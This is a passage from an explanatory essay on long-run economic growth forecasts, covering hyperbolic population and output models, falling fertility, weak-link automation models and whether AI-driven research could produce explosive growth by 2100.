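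Steady growth requires b to be exactly zero, which is an oddly precise condition. If b were −0.5, growth would fall from 2% in 2026 to 1.1% in 2100. According to Davidson, economists have looked for decades for a convincing reason why the feedback should balance exactly, and many of their models just assume that it does. He concludes that the steady growth since 1900 may well be temporary. Even if it is, it has already lasted more than a century and could easily continue until 2100.

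### More people, more ideas

The usual explanation for the long acceleration starts with the fact that many people can use the same idea at once. Any number of farmers can build ploughs from the same design, for example. If twice as many people have twice as many useful ideas, and everyone can use all of them, technology improves about twice as fast. For most of history, extra food led to more surviving children rather than richer families. In this account, more people had more ideas, which helped them produce more food, which in turn fed more people.

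Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) turned these two assumptions into a model of world population in which the growth rate is proportional to the number of people. This is the equation above with b = 1. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *1960* (2019) gives a simplified example. Suppose the population is 100 million in AD 1 and takes 1,000 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 200 million around the year 1000, 400 million in 1500, 800 million in 1750 and 1.6 billion in 1875. The doubling times (1,000 + 500 + 250 + …) add up to 2,000 years, so the population would become infinite around the year 2000.

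The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had found much the same curve in the data three decades before Kremer. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarding any that seemed merely to copy another. They fitted this formula, where N is population and t is the calendar year:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

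"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026," published in 1960, fitted a formula to historical population estimates with a typical error of about 7%. The formula implies that the annual population growth rate rises by about half a percentage point for every additional billion people. The paper attributes this to people's ability to communicate and form coalitions, which helps a larger population do better in its contest with nature. It also calculates that Charlemagne, with the evidence of his own day, could have predicted the date when the formula makes population infinite to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

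The title of the 1960 paper by von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date of doomsday as Friday 13 November 2026, which is von Foerster's birthday. In Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the precision a joke, since the margin of error was five and a half years either way. Rocha, who knew von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that he never expected a doomsday. He wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control on births that would keep the average family to just over two children.

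Kremer's best evidence comes from regions whose people could not share ideas. Ten thousand years ago, hunter-gatherers lived in Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island, all cut off from one another. By 1500, the regions' levels of technology ranked in the same order as their starting populations. Five regions can be ranked in 120 orders, so such a match would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. But the larger regions also had more species of plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have been the cause. Davidson lists the question among those that need more research.

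### The break around 1960

World population fell below von Foerster's curve because people chose to have fewer children. His formula gives almost 27 billion people for 2020, more than three times the actual number. The average woman had about 5.3 children in 1963 and has about 2.2 now (James 2026, *In 1963, the average woman on Earth had about 5.3 children*). That is close to the family size he wanted, and it happened without the "peoplo-stat" he proposed for controlling population.

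Writers date the break differently because the growth rate departed from the curve long before the population did. Slate Star Codex puts the break in 1961. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, and Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that population was even ahead of it in 1994. In the late 1960s, population was growing by about 2% a year, compared with only about 1.6% on the curve. Growth then slowed while the curve steepened, but population stayed ahead of the curve until the 1990s.

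The economy also broke from its trend, first in the richest countries. Births there began to fall around 1880 even though incomes were rising, and income per person has grown at a roughly constant rate since about 1900. Elsewhere, growing populations and the spread of industry kept world output accelerating until about 1960. Extra output was now making people richer instead of increasing their number. Machines multiplied the work each person could do, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things", so they did not restore the loop.

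Another possible cause is that good ideas became harder to find. Davidson tested this in several growth models by varying how fast the returns to research diminish, from a mild estimate based on ten thousand years of history to a severe one based on twentieth-century American data. Across that range, growth accelerated when extra output led to more people, and not otherwise. If the models are roughly right, this supports the fall in births as the main cause.

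The break makes forecasts that simply extend the curve much less reliable. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to world output since 10,000 BC. It puts the first year of explosive growth at around 2043, with an 80% chance that it falls between 2034 and 2065. But the same model puts growth in 2020 at about 7%, roughly twice the actual trend, and when Roodman fitted it to French incomes, every figure after 1870 was below its central estimate. Davidson built a variant that starts from the world's actual growth rate. Its central date is 2082, and its 80% range, from 2035 to 2870, is too wide to narrow down the date much.

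Growth has slowed before and then sped up again. Between 200 BC and AD 1000 it was slower than in the preceding thousand years, and the world economy grew only 1.7-fold. The slowdown since 1970 has been much shorter, but the economy has grown 5.4-fold in that time. If growth were hyperbolic, an increase that large should have raised the growth rate considerably. Davidson takes this as a weak sign that the slowdown has a systematic cause and isn't just bad luck.

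### A smooth curve or a few jumps

All these fits assume that growth sped up gradually before the modern era, and the evidence for that is thin. *Estimating World GDP* (DeLong, 1998) presents one of the few series of world output that reach back into prehistory. DeLong took his population figures from Kremer and his incomes from Angus Maddison, but the Maddison estimates of world income he used start in 1820, so he had to rely on assumptions for earlier dates. In one version he assumed that income per person in Asia and Africa did not change between 1500 and 1820, and in another that income per person always had the same relationship to population growth. A curve fitted to this series is therefore largely fitted to guesses about population, and the second version assumes a link between population and income that economists ought to test.

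The population guesses are also not independent of each other. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes, found only two serious attempts to estimate world output over the long run, DeLong's and the Maddison Project's. For dates before 1500, Maddison drew heavily on a single population atlas from 1978. DeLong warns, in a copy of his paper on Equitable Growth's website, that agreement among the authorities does not make their estimates correct.

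The population figures that DeLong uses imply these growth rates:

| Period | Population at the start | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 million | 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 million | 0.21% |
| 1750–1850 | 720 million | 0.51% |
| 1850–1900 | 1.2 billion | 0.81% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.8 billion | 0.66% |
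| 1950–1998 | 2.5 billion | 1.8% |

The growth rate clearly rose over the whole period, but most of the rise came after 1500, and growth was slower in the first millennium AD than in the millennium before. Because the early figures are so uncertain, Davidson thinks growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1600. In that case, growth accelerated only once, gradually, between about 1500 and 1900, rather than following a long hyperbola.

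In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson proposed a history of this kind, a series of growth modes that each have their own steady rate. Farming replaced hunting and gathering from about 10,000 BC, industry replaced farming from about 1700, and each change raised growth sharply. From the size and spacing of these jumps, Hanson tentatively predicts another by 2100, after which output would double every two weeks or faster. Doubling every two weeks would multiply output 67 million times in a year. Two jumps, or three in some versions of his model, are far too few to establish a pattern, and Davidson gives the prediction little weight.

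The evidence doesn't settle whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped from one steady rate to another. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions supports smooth acceleration, because it suggests that population and technology reinforced each other for thousands of years. The Industrial Revolution supports jumps, since growth then was faster than Roodman's model can easily explain. Hanson's account removes one argument for a singularity, that a smooth trend points to one this century. But under his account, a new growth mode could still begin without decades of gradual acceleration. We would expect 150 years of steady growth within a mode, so it gives no information about when the mode will end.

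Errors in the ancient data hardly affect the curve's predicted dates. When Roodman set the ancient figures to the top and then the bottom of their uncertainty ranges, his central date moved by less than five years, because growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now. Leaving out early data matters more. When Davidson refitted Roodman's model to shorter histories, the probability of explosive growth by 2100 stayed above 50% if the data began in 1300, but not if they began in 1600. The forecast therefore depends on the assumption that medieval economic data are relevant to the economy of 2100, which a sceptic could reasonably reject.

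### How AI could restore the loop

Davidson accepts that falling births broke the loop, but he argues that AI could restore it. This is his main argument, and it doesn't depend on the curve. He imagines Google announcing robots that can do any job for less than a human worker costs. Companies could then spend their profits on more robot workers, as farming societies once turned extra food into more people. More ideas would produce more output, more output would pay for more AI systems, and those systems would produce more ideas.

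The argument depends on what economists call increasing returns. If a country doubles its factories and its workers, it can make everything it makes now a second time, so output doubles. If its technology also improves, output more than doubles. Today a country can use its output to build factories and pay for research, but it can't use it to manufacture adults. With AI workers it could expand all three, and Davidson finds that a wide range of growth models then produce accelerating growth, including models that economists designed for the steady twentieth century. (Models that divide the economy into separate tasks give more mixed results.)

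Slate Star Codex also suggests that AI might turn money into researchers. A commenter who worked on energy storage objected that AI would make human researchers more productive long before it did research itself. Alexander agreed, but doubted that this would be enough for hyperbolic growth. If one AI assistant doubles a scientist's output, a second won't necessarily triple it, so the number of scientists would still limit growth unless AI could replace them.

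In the main text of his report, Davidson puts the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplies a chance of at least 30% that sufficiently capable AI arrives in time by a chance of at least a third that it then causes explosive growth. In an appendix he gives his actual estimate, about 30%, and adds that on a different day he might say 15% or 60%. That estimate uses a 45% chance that by 2080 there will be a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any remote job as well as a top-quality human. He based the 45% mostly on a colleague's study of when the necessary computing power would become affordable. He wrote in 2021, before the current generation of AI, so this figure needs updating more than the rest of his estimate.

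The most natural of the many objections Davidson considers is that no country has ever grown by more than about 10% a year, even when catching up with richer ones. He replies that people in 1750 could have ruled out 3% growth on the same grounds. That is a good reason not to call 30% impossible, but he concedes that a tenfold increase in the growth rate by 2100 would be quicker than any in history. Another objection is that a model that predicts infinite output must be wrong. The economist Robert Solow joked that it is one thing for a quantity to grow without limit and another for it to "exceed any stated bound before Christmas". Davidson answers that many good theories hold only within limits, and that this one could describe several decades of very fast growth before physical constraints slowed it.

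Davidson takes the lack of visible signs of explosive growth more seriously. The economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests of whether the American economy was heading for such growth, and ran them on data up to 2014. One test, for example, was whether capital's share of income was rising fast enough. Five of the tests pointed away from explosive growth. The other two pointed towards it, but so slowly that extending the trends would put it around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his probability of explosive growth before 2040, but hardly changed it for the second half of the century.

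The objection that best fits the moderate scenario is that something other than intelligence would hold growth back. Drug trials take years however clever their designers are, mines and power stations take time to build, and governments may restrict what AI can do. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that such a bottleneck would prevent 30% growth, because the rewards for removing it would be huge and one willing country might be enough. He also says he spent very little time on the question, although his overall estimate depends heavily on the answer.

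### How long 2% growth can last

Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, argues that even steady growth is an extraordinary thing to expect. In *This Can't Go On*, he calculates that an economy growing by 2% a year would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size after 8,200 years. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Energy use would reach a limit sooner. If it grew by 2.3% a year, it would equal the combined output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

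Karnofsky concludes that growth must eventually stagnate, explode until it reaches its limits, or end in collapse. That is very hard to dispute over the next ten thousand years, but we can infer almost nothing from it about 2050 or 2100. At 2% a year, the economy would be a little over four times its present size in 2100, far too small for the number of atoms in the galaxy to limit it. The 74 years to 2100 are less than 1% of Karnofsky's 8,200. If growth were equally likely to end in any of those 8,200 years, the chance of its ending this century would be under 1%.

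Karnofsky's argument is more useful as a warning against assuming that recent growth is normal. Growth of a few percent a year has lasted only a couple of centuries, out of thousands of years of civilisation. This is easy to miss on a chart of the world economy that begins in 1950, where growth looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. People who expect this growth to continue are relying on a short and unusual stretch of history, even if they need it to last for only one more lifetime.

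### Fewer people and harder ideas

If AI doesn't restore the loop, the same theory predicts that growth will slow. The United Nations projects that around 2050, births per woman will fall below the replacement rate, the number that keeps a population constant. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis concluding that this has probably happened already. Population keeps growing for decades afterward because large generations born earlier are still having children, but the supply of new researchers eventually shrinks.

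The economist Dean Spears has warned that an "unprecedented decline" in population would mean slower growth and less innovation. Demographers who spoke to the Taipei Times (2023) called this concern more speculation than science, and thought a dramatic collapse unlikely within the next hundred years. They are probably right about collapse, but a slowdown in new ideas requires only that the number of researchers grow more slowly than it did in the last century.

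This is because ideas have become harder to find. Economists often write the growth of technology as

dA/dt = A^φ × X

where A is the level of technology, X is research effort and φ measures whether past discoveries make the next ones easier or harder. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose 2020 study Davidson uses, estimate φ at about −2.1 for the United States. To keep technology growing by 1% a year, research effort must then grow by 1 − φ, or 3.1%, a year. If effort stopped growing in 2026, technological growth of 1% a year would fall to about 0.6% by 2050 and 0.3% by 2100. The AI researcher François Chollet describes the same pattern less formally in *The Singularity is not coming*. He argues that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years, and perhaps slightly less, despite an exponential rise in the resources that science consumed.

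Countries can delay the slowdown by training a larger share of their people as researchers. They have room to do so because most of the world's talented children still grow up far from a good laboratory. This could sustain research for decades, perhaps to 2100, but not indefinitely, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

Davidson considers a slowdown the most likely outcome for the century. He gives a probability of about 40% to world income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year, 25% to growth between 1.5% and 5%, and 8% to a period of at least 20 years above 5% that never becomes explosive. A slowdown could lead to very different futures. At 1.4% a year, income per person would rise 2.8-fold by 2100, more than it rose in the United States between 1900 and 1950, but at 0.5% a year it would rise by less than half.

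## Growth models: when automation speeds growth slowly and when it explodes

Davidson (2021) found that most growth models predict accelerating growth if AI can do every job. The models disagree far more about a world in which AI does most of the work and people do the rest. The moderate scenario requires ordinary growth to continue in such a world, perhaps for decades, so it depends on how much the remaining human work limits growth.

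The Stanford economist Charles Jones expects weak links to hold growth back a great deal. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to delay the speed-up and suspects that they may hasten the harms.

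Weak links are tasks essential to production, so the slowest-improving ones limit total output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, explains the idea with the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle, and the shuttle's other parts, however good, could not make up for it. Michael Kremer, the economist who modelled population growth, built a theory of production on the same principle.

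### The arithmetic of weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the economy as a long list of essential tasks. Either labour or capital can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. A machine can completely replace a person at a given task, but doing more of one task is a poor substitute for another task. For example, a hospital with unlimited scanners and no nurses can't treat anyone.

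Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ, to measure how easily extra output of one task makes up for a shortage of another. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of any one task makes total output unlimited. If σ is below 1, total output stays finite as long as any essential task remains scarce.

Suppose that machines start doing a share *s* of production, measured by cost, for free and in unlimited amounts, and that nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

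(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent equals 1 and the formula becomes 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy, so infinite free software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Making half of production free would double output, and making 99% free would multiply it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes at the end, with the step from 98% to 99% adding 50 times today's output.

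The results depend heavily on σ, as these multiples of today's output show.

| Share of production made free | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 7.2 | 100 | 1 million |

Jones and Tonetti assign a share of roughly one third to cognitive labour, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. They use an elasticity (σ) of 0.3, so unlimited free cognitive work would make the economy less than a fifth larger. Conversable Economist reports an even smaller effect for the share automated from Jones's essay, a 19% gain from automating half of all inputs, which matches the formula when σ is 0.2.

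These figures understate the long-run gains because, in the formula, displaced workers stay idle. If all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, the exponent would rise to 1/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.5, automating half of production would then quadruple output. In practice, some workers would retrain and others would not, so the gain would fall between doubling and quadrupling. Jones and Tonetti do let workers move between tasks in their simulations of the future.

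Their evidence for a low elasticity, σ, comes partly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. The preferred average in one review of these studies is 0.3, and newer studies find 0.4 to 0.7. In their model these figures are upper limits on σ, because they also include the effect of firms switching whole tasks from people to machines.

The history of computing also supports them. If businesses could easily substitute cheap computing for other inputs, they should have spent a growing share of their money on it. Computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power has grown enormously. This is good evidence about the computers of the past 40 years, but they could do only narrow tasks, and an AI that could learn most jobs might behave differently.

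### Seventy years of automation

In this model, a firm automates a task when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so it saves nothing at first. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a college graduate today would be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

They split the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) into two parts:

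TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. The −0.1% is the baseline, which covers people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of productivity. Nearly all the growth came from machines improving at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

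The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines do, which no statistical agency collects. Jones and Tonetti got estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches for sources and writes reports. They told it to list at least 100 essential tasks for a sector, all of which people could in principle do, and to estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. The estimates for private business average 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

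Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the ones they already did. At least 87% of the later growth in private-business productivity would have been lost, because the two-thirds of the work that machines didn't do would have limited output, however good machines became at the other third. In farming, where machines already did nearly half the tasks in 1950, the loss would have been smaller, at 28%.

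The 87% figure is rough. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, which would mean that productivity fell after 1950. More seriously, if the real pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, machines' estimated advantage over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the loss in that case. In their January 2026 draft, they called using ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results and attributed essentially all the growth to automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts the share at around half. The paper is still preliminary, and its basic claim that growth depended on giving machines more kinds of work is safer than any of these percentages.

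### Two simulations of the future

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. A fixed share of output pays for it, and the resulting ideas improve machines much more than people. Better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. In the model, ideas also become harder to find, at about the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated.

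The outcome depends on how fast machines improve. In one simulation, machines throughout the economy keep the 3.6-point advantage they have had in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, according to the paper's introduction, though its charts show growth reaching that rate around 2060. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been without any acceleration. Jones showed revised figures in a May 2026 talk, in which the gain is 15% and growth reaches 3.0% by about 2080.

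This is very close to the moderate scenario. If growth averaged 2.5% from 2026 to 2100, incomes would rise about sixfold, far more than in 1900–1950, and growth would not come near the explosive threshold in any year. People would remain indispensable, though they would do much less of the work. If machines kept taking over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, people's share of tasks would fall from 19% in 2023 to about 5% in 2100. In the baseline simulation, people still earn more than 60% of income, because the few tasks left to them are the scarce ones.

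Jones calls the other simulation "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It assumes that every machine in the economy improves as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. In Jones's revised figures, growth reaches 13% by 2040.

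The simulation starts in 2020, with growth already at 4.2%, and reaches infinite income around 2060. Real American incomes have grown much more slowly than that since 2020, so the result is better read as about 40 years from when machines everywhere start to improve as computers have. If that started in 2026, income would become infinite around 2066, and if it started in 2060, around 2100.

Jones and Tonetti also vary whether machines can ever do everything. They suggest that people may go on doing some tasks for decades, such as caring for dementia patients or teaching kindergarten. In the baseline simulation, the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In a second version, people always keep 3% of tasks, and in a third, machines eventually do them all. When machines improve at the historical rate, incomes in the three versions are indistinguishable for 75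 years. When machines improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes if they eventually do every task, but eventually settles at the slow pace of human improvement if people keep 3%. Whether machines can ever do every task therefore matters for 2100 only if automation is fast.

### Why growth might speed up sooner

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) uses this paper to explain why the two groups' forecasts are so far apart. Economists treat production bottlenecks as serious constraints, while many AI researchers expect AI to remove them.

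One reason to expect this is that people can aim research at bottlenecks. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task by the same percentage, so nobody can concentrate on the tasks that limit output. In reality, as Jones himself notes, those tasks are the most profitable to improve. If care homes spent most of their budgets on night staff, any company that built a reliable night-care robot would make a fortune.

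But firms have had the same incentive since 1950, so the 1.7% of remaining tasks that machines took over each year already reflects engineers' efforts to remove expensive bottlenecks. The objection holds only if AI makes bottlenecks easier to remove than they used to be. That's quite plausible for bottlenecks in software, but less so for those that depend on skilled manual work.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that the historical trend is out of date because the data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have affected them much. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general labour by around 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% by 2040. The elasticity of substitution would then hardly matter, because people would no longer be the weak links, although energy might be.

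The blogger thinks that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce explosive growth with faster automation as an input, so the dispute is mostly about when capable robots will arrive. The blogger relies on AI's rapid progress at cognitive tasks and assumes that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. The post cites promising demonstrations of robot dexterity, but these are weak evidence about when millions of robots will be doing paid work. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which is still spreading more than 20 years after a famous desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005. I wouldn't expect general-purpose robots to take that long just because cars did, but reaching mass use by 2030 would mean getting there from demonstrations in about four years.

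A digital worker that has learned a job can also be copied onto as many computers as its owner can buy, whereas a new surgeon takes decades to raise and train. If machines could do all the work of building more machines, growth would depend on how quickly the economy's equipment could reproduce itself. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a forum post, estimates that speed from government tables of what each American industry buys from the others. It finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year with no better technology than today's. This is the maximum speed, because it requires the economy to concentrate on the industries that matter most for making more machines.

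Trammell and Korinek (2023), in their review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion about full automation. They find that machines able to replicate themselves would have a dramatic effect even if people still did all the research. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything. Copying adds much less while automation is partial. Copies of an AI lawyer can't rewire a house, and every copy needs chips and electricity, which is why computing power mattered so much in Sytsma's simulations for RAND.

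### When AI research feeds itself

Recursive self-improvement is a more serious problem for the slow simulation. Jones and Tonetti tie the growth of ideas to the output of the whole economy, so in their model AI research can't speed up sharply while hospitals and building sites stay as they are. But AI research is mostly done on computers, and AI companies already report that AI speeds up their own research.

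In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) divide research into connected fields. Progress in one field helps the others. For example, better software helps engineers design better chips, which then run better software. Progress also raises output, which pays for more research in every field. Either feedback loop alone might be too weak to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but the two together might be strong enough.

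Suppose, for illustration, that each 1% gain in technology leads to a further 0.8% through discoveries in other fields and 0.3% through larger research budgets. With either effect alone, each round of progress would be smaller than the last. Together they add 1.1%, so each round is larger, as in the chain reaction that Yudkowsky described.

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, plus 5% of the work in other fields, leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. They report that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if machines take over tasks fast enough. The six years start when AI does all software research, and the simulation gives no date for that. The result also depends on the kind of rapid automation that Jones and Tonetti doubt.

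*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the idea of weak links to AI research itself. In many models, enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, thinks this is absurd for AI research, because it implies that some number of first-year students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore measures two kinds of progress separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks.

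A self-sustaining acceleration needs AI both to become cheaper to run and to learn new tasks. The tasks that only people can do would soon limit the pace if AI learned no new ones, and the same chips would have to cover more and more work if it became no cheaper to run. Tadepalli asks how many times each kind of progress doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Both numbers must exceed 1, or each round of progress yields less than the next one requires.

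He estimates the figure for capability at 3.45, with a 95% range from 0.60 to 8.22, based largely on measurements by the evaluation organisation METR of the length of tasks AI can complete. For efficiency he gets 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random many times, both figures exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws.

An explosion in Tadepalli's sense could still be very gradual. If the limiting figure is 1.07, his formula implies that a tenfold increase in total research ever done would make AI technology improve only about 17% faster. At 2.52, the top of the range for efficiency, the same increase would make it improve about 33 times as fast if capability kept up. The 49% therefore includes explosions that would look almost like ordinary growth for decades, as well as ones that would be over very quickly.

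Tadepalli also leaves out some factors that would speed up progress and others that would slow it down. He holds the number of chips and human researchers fixed, although AI companies are adding both, which would make progress faster. He counts the computing power needed to run AI researchers, but not what they would need to train new models and test ideas. A shortage of computing power for experiments could stop an explosion that his model allows.

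There may also be a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how many there already are. This is implausible for millions of AI researchers, because they would have to find millions of useful things to do at the same time and then combine the results. According to the post, a technological explosion is still probable once AI automates research, but it may come later.

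Even an explosion in AI research would not immediately spread to other sciences. According to the economist Benjamin Jones (2025), how much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the remaining bottlenecks are. Bottlenecks are weaker in software design, where an AI can test an idea by running it, than in cancer research, where a new treatment still needs a long trial.

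### Fast growth without runaway growth

A model can also produce extraordinary growth with hardly any contribution from AI research. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, simulates the American economy from 2026 to 2030. Korinek also co-wrote the paper whose model reaches a singularity within six years, and Charles Jones co-wrote the one in which growth is barely above 2% in 2030, so the three papers differ more because of their assumptions than because of who wrote them.

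They set the elasticity at 0.5 and let AI affect only cognitive work. In the modest scenario, output in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI, and unemployment rises by 0.1 percentage points. In the substantial scenario, output is 8.3% higher, close to the median expectation among the 10,980 American adults they surveyed. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 34% higher in jobs such as construction and 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs.

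Growth of 15% a year can be consistent with the small gains in the arithmetic of weak links, because that arithmetic gives only the total gain, while the growth rate depends on how quickly the gain arrives. If automating half of production doubles output, growth averages 15% a year when the change takes five years and 1.4% when it takes fifty. To reach 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, output would have to double in less than three years. Such a burst also ends when AI has taken over all the work it can do, unless machines then move on to physical tasks.

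Faster research adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios. Korinek and colleagues call this surprising, but say it is probably a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model can't produce a singularity, so its results aren't evidence against one. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030, and they don't assign probabilities to the scenarios.

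A few years of 15% growth would be hard to call moderate, even if growth then returned to normal. Such a period would pass two of the three tests for the moderate scenario, because people would still run the economy and have the same bodies and minds. But one in five office workers would lose their jobs within about four years, far faster than farm work declined between 1900 and 1950.

### The numbers that decide between the two futures

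Jones and Tonetti offer a shortcut for judging whether growth will eventually explode:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + *x* / (1 − σ)) / 3%

Here *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, 0.5% is the assumed rate at which people improve, and 3% is the growth rate of total output. If Φ is above 1, the feedback from ideas is strong enough for growth to explode. Φ − 1 plays the same role as the exponent *b* in the equation for hyperbolic growth.

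With σ at 0.3 and *x* at 1.7%, as in American private business since 1950, Φ is 0.98. That is almost exactly on the dividing line, so a modest error in σ or *x* could move the economy across it. With *x* at 4%, as in the computer industry, Φ is about 2.1. If σ is 0.2, which Bayesian Investor reports from a newer version of the paper, an explosion requires *x* to exceed 2.0%. If σ is 0.5, as Korinek and colleagues assume, the threshold is 1.25%, which the historical pace of automation already exceeds.

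Being just over the line would make little difference this century, however. With σ at 0.5 and *x* at 1.7%, Φ is 1.3. If growth starts at 2%, the hyperbolic equation then gives infinite output in about 170 years (1/(0.3 × 0.02)). The equation also tends to give dates that are too early. In the computer-industry case, it gives an explosion after 23 years, compared with about 40 in the full simulation.

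If Φ stays below 1, population growth matters too, because the model's long-run growth rate is Φ*n*/(1 − Φ), where *n* is the rate of population growth. Jones and Tonetti assume that population grows by 1% a year and set Φ at 0.95 in their full calculation, so growth eventually climbs to 19% a year, though only after a very long time. If population stopped growing, the long-run rate would be zero. Falling birth rates could therefore turn the slow acceleration into a slowdown, unless machines replaced people quickly enough to push Φ above 1.

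The pace at which machines take over the work people still do is therefore the most important number for 2050 and 2100. At 1.7% a year, machines take over half of the remaining work every 41 years, and at 4%, every 17 years. Cognitive AI alone can raise the pace for a while, but machines would also have to do physical jobs to keep it high. Explosive growth this century therefore probably requires cheap, capable robots as well as highly capable software.

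AI research could change that conclusion if it sped up enough to design those robots within a few years. The best indicator of whether it will is how fast AI's efficiency improves. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software explosion happens in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fastest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ about tenfold. The companies that build the largest models could narrow that range, but so far each publishes different statistics on how much AI speeds up its research.

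## What economists, forecasters and markets expect

The growth models show what would follow from a given pace of automation, but not how likely that pace is. To estimate the odds, researchers have surveyed economists, AI specialists and people with a record of accurate forecasting. They have also studied bond prices, which partly depend on how rich investors expect to be. Forecasts for the next 25 years are mostly of moderate change. The few forecasts for 2100 and beyond are much wilder, and hardly any of the forecasters will live long enough to check them.

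### A survey of the American economy to 2050

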